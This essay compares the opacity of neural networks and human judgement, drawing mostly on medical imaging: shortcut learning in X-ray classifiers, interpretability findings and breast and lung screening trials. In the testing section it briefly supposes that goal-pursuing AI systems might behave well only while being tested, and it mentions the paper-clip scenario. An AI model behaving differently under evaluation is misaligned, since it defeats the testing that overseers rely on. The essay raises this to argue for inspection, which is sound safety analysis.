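Several recent papers question whether the causes of a decision matter at all. *Justifiability and AI* draws a distinction much like Buckner's, between motivating reasons, which lead someone to a decision, and normative reasons, which count in favour of it. For example, a doctor may recommend an operation because it is profitable, even though the patient's condition is a good reason to perform it.

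Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need to understand why an algorithm's decision is correct, and that this does more for fairness, trust and the ability to challenge a decision than transparency about the algorithm does. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (2024) makes a similar case about the law, in response to critics who think that a system without motives can't provide justifying reasons. It argues that only the quality of the reasons should count, since human motives are hidden too.

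If this is right, a network that can justify its answers as well as a person can is no more opaque than the person in the respect that matters. The idea suits perception because the justification, such as the patches around the panda's eyes, is often visible in the picture.

But the value of a justification depends on whether the listener can judge it. Most patients can't tell whether a shadow on their scan really has the edge of a tumour. A fluent system might also find plausible reasons for a wrong answer, as people did for the wrong photograph. And even a good justification covers only one decision, while checking whether the system treats similar cases alike, which was Norvig's worry about the loan, requires comparing many.

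### Responsibility for the design

Even if people and networks were equally opaque today, engineers might be able to change the networks. Günther and Kasirzadeh make this argument using the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to a system that adjusted the plane's pitch, and the system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high leaves out its heavy reliance on a single sensor, which its designers could have changed.

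People's behaviour sometimes calls for the same kind of explanation. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than any belief or desire. But scientists often can't trace a human decision to the wiring of the brain, and they can't easily change that wiring. Günther and Kasirzadeh hold engineers more responsible for what an algorithm does because engineers can inspect and redesign it. From this they infer that algorithms should face a higher standard by default, though a large enough benefit from an opaque system could override it.

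This is a strong reply to the claim that people and networks can be excused for the same reason. We don't demand a full explanation from people partly because they can't give one. A network's developers don't have that excuse if they could reasonably find out more. In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh have since argued this, and Zerilli and colleagues' own argument allows a stricter standard for machines when they have the potential to do better.

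The aircraft is an imperfect example, because its fault was in a design that engineers could describe clearly. A deep classifier's weights come from training, and a fault in them may be much harder to find.

*Shark or Baseball?* describes a closer case. Shan Carter of Google, Chris Olah of OpenAI and their colleagues made a map of the visual patterns that activate different combinations of units in an image classifier. One pattern linked to sharks looked like a row of teeth, or possibly the stitching on a baseball. When the researchers put a small picture of a baseball in the corner of a photograph of a whale, the network's classification changed to shark. By looking inside the network, they had found a weakness that few people would have thought to test for.

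### Stable, uniform and safe

Hill accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI is as transparent as people, but argues that the same amount of opacity can be acceptable in people and dangerous in machines. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same from person to person, and long experience has shown roughly what they lead people to do. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals.

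Hill's most extreme example comes from writers who fear that an AI might follow its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. No human decision maker would choose that, however little they understood their own mind. Discrimination is a more ordinary example. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too, and Hill considers this a powerful reply if machines only repeat human prejudice. He worries more that machines will introduce new forms of prejudice, hidden in new ways.

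Hill doesn't regard this as a double standard, because he would treat people the same way. If new kinds of human appeared as quickly as new AI systems do, with minds as varied and perhaps as indifferent to others, he thinks we shouldn't trust them with decisions. If there were only one kind of AI, and people had observed it long enough to find it as predictable as a human, the difference might disappear.

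One could reply that higher stakes already call for a higher standard, whether a person or a model decides. This reply works for the paper clip example but not for a radiologist and a network that read the same scan, where the stakes are equal. Hill argues that the radiologist's likely errors are more familiar.

Vision research supports some of this. Findings about human eyes stay valid for decades, and people's mistakes resemble each other's more than they resemble networks' mistakes. In other ways networks are more stable and uniform than Hill suggests. A classifier with fixed weights doesn't get tired, and copies of it in a thousand hospitals will make the same mistakes. Many current multimodal models also seem to fail visual tasks for the same reasons.

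Uniformity among observers makes errors easier to predict, but a second opinion won't catch a mistake that every observer makes. Safety also depends on how people use the system. An ordinary image classifier only produces labels and can't make plans, but a wrong label can still be dangerous if a self-driving car relies on it.

### More transparency or more testing

Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency, but his argument doesn't quite establish this. If the problem is that nobody knows how a new classifier will behave, engineers could also find out by testing it. They would need to test it more widely than they would test a person, including on rare objects, damaged images and deliberate attacks, and repeat the tests whenever they replaced it. This testing would address the worry about instability even if the network remained completely opaque.

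The kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues favour would do less to address Hill's worry. Hill points out that a dangerous system might give plausible reasons for its decisions, and that these could hide what would otherwise alarm people. This is a reason for experts to look inside the system rather than for the system to give its users better explanations.

Looking inside is most useful where testing runs out. If a network fails on a proportion *p* of images, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is

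(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A network that fails on one image in 1,000 would classify 1,000 test images without a mistake about 37 percent of the time, and 3,000 about 5 percent of the time. Larger tests can find rarer failures, but their results apply only to images like the ones tested, and few test collections would include a whale with a baseball in the corner.

For most image classifiers, Hill's point therefore supports testing more first, then using inspection to decide what else to test. The case for transparency is stronger for systems that can pursue goals, because they might behave well only while people are testing them. However, an inspection that finds nothing wrong may have missed a problem. In *Shark or Baseball?*, Olah warns that researchers may fool themselves by looking for familiar concepts inside a network. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who wasn't involved in the work, adds that networks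 have grown faster than the tools for interpreting them.

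## What can justify relying on an unexplained judgement

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80 percent of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90 percent but can't explain how it works. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. *All Boxes Are Black* quotes the question and two replies. Vicki Boykis, who works with data, suggested that the choice would more likely be between two badly maintained, opaque programs that each cure 80 percent. Peter Wang, the head of the software company Anaconda, pointed out that medicine already contains black boxes, since anyone who swallows a pill is weighing a likely cure against likely complications.

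Anyone who accepts Hinton's numbers has little reason to ban the AI. But the example assumes that people know the cure rate, that it applies to this patient, and that it will stay the same.

Any of these assumptions could be false. If the AI had treated only 20 patients and cured 18, its cure rate would be 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 70 to 97 percent, which includes the human's 80 percent. An average can also hide large differences between patients. If nine in ten patients have a common tumour, and the AI cures 95 percent of them but only 45 percent of those with a rare one, its overall rate is still 90 percent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45). A patient with the rare tumour should still choose the human surgeon if that surgeon cures 80 percent of both groups. Last year's rate also may not hold after the company updates the program.

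Wang's comparison with pills is helpful because doctors often rely on trials to prescribe drugs without knowing why they work. But a program can change from one month to the next, while every tablet of a drug contains the same compound.

### Why people trust their eyes

People can't explain how they see, but they have good evidence that their sight works. Someone who reaches for a cup finds out immediately whether it was where it seemed to be, and people have been testing their sight this way since infancy. People's eyes and brains are also built alike, which is part of what Hill means by calling human processes stable and uniform. One person's experience is therefore evidence about another's, so a driver can assume that other drivers will see a red light.

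People also know some of the conditions in which sight fails. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, but anyone who has seen this before knows not to trust the appearance. They can check by running a hand along the stick, because touch doesn't depend on light and so the bending of light doesn't affect it. Asking another person to look can catch a lapse of attention but not this illusion, because the other person will see a bent stick too.

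When assessing a model, engineers can find substitutes for most of the evidence that supports trusting human vision. Testing establishes the model's record of accuracy, and tests on difficult images can reveal its equivalent of illusions. A biopsy can check the model's reading of a scan, as touch can check whether a stick in water is bent. The evidence from people's shared visual system is harder to replace, since people can't use their own experience of seeing to guess when a network will fail. But copies of a network also share a design, so one hospital's results are evidence about the same version elsewhere, provided the patients and scanners are similar.

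Everyday experience gives much weaker grounds for trusting a radiologist's reading of a mammogram than for trusting ordinary sight, because it doesn't teach people which shadows are cancer. Hospitals trust radiologists because of their training and results, and the results are far from perfect. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from Germany, where two radiologists read each scan and the screening programme detected about 70 to 72 percent of cancers. Medical imaging is a fair place to compare people and networks, because trust in either has to rest on measured results.

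### Networks that recognise the hospital

A classifier's good record can mislead if the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In the data, 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York were labelled as pneumonia, but only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana.

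A convolutional network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new X-rays from both places combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. More strangely, it scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

This measure compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. When the researchers mixed the two hospitals' images, many pairs consisted of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A network could rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospitals. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

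A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two hospitals. It could use the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

To find out whether networks exploit this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital:

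| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | Score on new images from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks scored on familiar hospitals and the worse they scored in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap between the columns is too large to be chance. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

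Differences in disease rates also affect calibration. A network is well calibrated if, among all the images it gives a 30 percent chance of disease, about 30 percent do show the disease. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the image = odds before seeing the image × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an image is among sick patients than healthy ones. At Mount Sinai the odds before seeing an image are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. If a network correctly gives an X-ray there a 50 percent chance of pneumonia, the odds are 1 and the likelihood ratio is about 1.92. At the NIH the starting odds are only 0.012, so the same X-ray should get odds of 0.023, which is a chance of about 2.3 percent. A hospital therefore has to recalibrate a network on its own patients. Recalibration corrects the percentages, but a network that relies on a shortcut will still rank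 the patients badly.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a more extreme case. Several groups had trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks this way, the networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

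Heat maps suggested that the networks were using the left and right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. To check, the researchers swapped markers between X-rays. Adding a marker typical of the COVID-19 images made the network rate the disease as more likely. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect.

They also warn that a network can pass a test at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. If more men than women test positive at every hospital, a network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray will do better than chance at all of them without detecting any disease.

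DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before using these systems. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the heat maps only suggested which features to test, while the swaps confirmed them. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the images before anyone relies on a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this with networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. The networks detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such a search finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

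### When an accurate prediction gives bad advice

Some faults don't reduce accuracy. The Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the others could be treated at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But the team had also trained a program that produced readable rules, and one rule was to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

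The pattern in the records was real. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they rarely had severe complications. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, reasoned that if the readable program had learned this pattern, the networks must have learned it too.

More testing on the hospital's records would not have revealed the problem, because its patients with asthma did do well. The prediction was correct for patients who got intensive care, but using it to withhold that care would have been dangerous. Because the rule was readable, any doctor could see that it was bad advice.

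Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs might learn to detect the tube instead, and do well at every hospital that tested it on such images. But it would miss patients who had just arrived in the emergency department and had no tube yet. Testing can reveal this fault only if it uses patients at the stage when doctors would consult the network.

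### AI in breast and lung screening

Trials in working clinics avoid many of these problems because they test a network on the patients and decisions it is meant for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women and the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening so far. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

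The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening itself found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. These figures account for the trial's sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found:

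with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%.

Both groups had a specificity of 98.5 percent, so the AI did not cause more false alarms. The higher sensitivity is encouraging but a little ambiguous, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers are a better test, and the difference in these between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that screening with this AI is about as safe as standard screening and takes much less work. It probably also finds more of the cancers that would cause harm.

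A larger study in Germany was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women whose radiologists chose for each scan whether to use AI. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. About the same share of women in each group were called back for more tests. The adjustment may have missed some differences between the scans, but the result agrees with the Swedish trial.

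Neither study tested an AI working alone. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder, he now says he was too quick and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

A network can also work as intended without benefiting patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts, in which an AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on randomly chosen days. Radiologists finished their reports after a median of 34 hours with the AI and 47 without. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way, and lung cancer patients got their diagnosis after 44 days with the AI and 46 without, a difference that could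 easily be chance. The delays probably came after the X-ray report, from shortages of staff and scanners.

A good trial result applies only to the version of the program that was tested. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of a system called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that this version gave its highest score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, while version 2.1 did so for 93.5 percent. This update seems to be an improvement, but another update might not be.

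Results also vary between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined earlier studies and found an average area under the curve of about 0.89 for AI reading scans alone. Its prediction for a new programme ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, so a hospital can't assume it will get the average. Hospitals need to test a system locally and keep comparing its answers with later diagnoses. England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial should provide much more evidence about how results vary.

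### When two readers miss the same cancers

If a network replaces a radiologist, it helps if the network sees images as radiologists do, because colleagues can then anticipate its mistakes. If the network works alongside a radiologist as a second reader, similarity is a disadvantage, because the pair misses a cancer only when both miss it, and readers who see alike are more likely to miss the same cancers.

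Suppose each reader is right about 90 percent of scans. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If their errors overlap more than chance predicts, the figure is higher. For two readers with the same error rate *e* and an error consistency of κ,

share of scans both get wrong = κ*e* + (1 − κ)*e*².

With κ at 0.4, this is 0.04 + 0.006, or 4.6 percent. In 10,000 scans, the two readers would be wrong together on 460 instead of 100, although neither has become less accurate.

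The lung cancer trial provides a real example. Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, radiologists and the AI had judged the X-rays as follows:

| | AI: abnormal | AI: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: abnormal | 450 | 22 |
| Radiologist: normal | 53 | 33 |

The radiologists called 86 of these 558 X-rays normal and the AI called 55 normal. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on "normal" for between 8 and 9 patients (86 × 55/558). They agreed on 33, which gives an error consistency of about 0.40. Those 33 patients waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both readers had seen something abnormal.

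This doesn't show that the AI and the radiologists see alike. Some of the tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray, in which case any reader would have missed them. The AI was also available throughout the trial and could have influenced the radiologists.

The way a hospital combines two readers can affect how independent they are. In the German study, radiologists first judged each scan without the AI's help in finding suspicious areas. If they called a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Of the 2,233 alerts, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, though the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had tagged as normal.

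But the radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they started reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on untagged scans. That may be a sensible use of time, since tagged scans are less likely to show cancer. It also makes a radiologist more likely to miss a cancer that the AI has missed.

A second reader with very different errors also creates extra work, because someone has to settle the disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced one of two human readers with an AI, using past scans of about 46,000 women in London. Cases needing a further decision rose from 3,449 to 5,283, though total reading time still fell by an estimated 40 percent.

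### Whether reliability is enough

Some writers on medical ethics think doctors should accept a reliable system even if nobody can explain it. Their best argument is historical. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Some well-explained treatments, however, were harmful. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until trials disproved it. On this view, more patients may die if a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes the phrase "lethal prejudice" as a charge against this preference.

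Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people can be justified in believing a black box's output if they have good evidence that the process behind it is reliable, such as successful tests and a record of past use. They don't think such evidence settles whether a doctor should act on the output. A reliable prediction that a treatment will extend a patient's life doesn't show that the patient would want the treatment.

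The argument from medicine is convincing when the evidence comes from trials. But a test on stored images is much weaker evidence than a trial, as the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks show, and many networks have only been tested that way. The asthma case is a further problem, because the networks there were reliable by the team's measure.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. The preference alone is a weak reason to accept more missed cancers, but it matters more if it changes how clinicians use a system's answers.

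Warren and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Readings by one person and the AI initially flagged 32 percent of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 15 percent for two people. After people settled the disagreements between readings, the figures fell to 9 and 6 percent, so most of the AI's advantage disappeared. In total, people overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Warren and colleagues suggest that the readers may not have been able to see why the AI had flagged these scans.

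A better explanation wouldn't have corrected the readers' decision in all 93 cases. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of those, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so the readers had good reason to doubt it. In another 44, it had marked the cancer, though often along with false alarms. The readers also correctly overruled the AI on thousands of healthy women. Even so, a reliable system is less useful if its users can't tell which of its answers are right.

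The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. She told Nautilus that a complex model can have many possible explanations, and asked whether you would "just pick the one you 'want' to be correct".

Rudin's proposal works best for data like the Pittsburgh records, where each input has a name and a doctor can judge whether a rule about asthma makes sense. The pixels of an X-ray have no such names, and Rudin says that for vision, interpretations are "completely within the eye of the beholder". If a readable model can match a network's accuracy on scans, a hospital should choose it, because the hospital would gain another way to find mistakes without making diagnoses less accurate. If it can't, the hospital has to weigh the additional cancers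 it would miss by using the readable model against the hidden faults it might catch, and it can learn how large either number is only through trials and follow-up.
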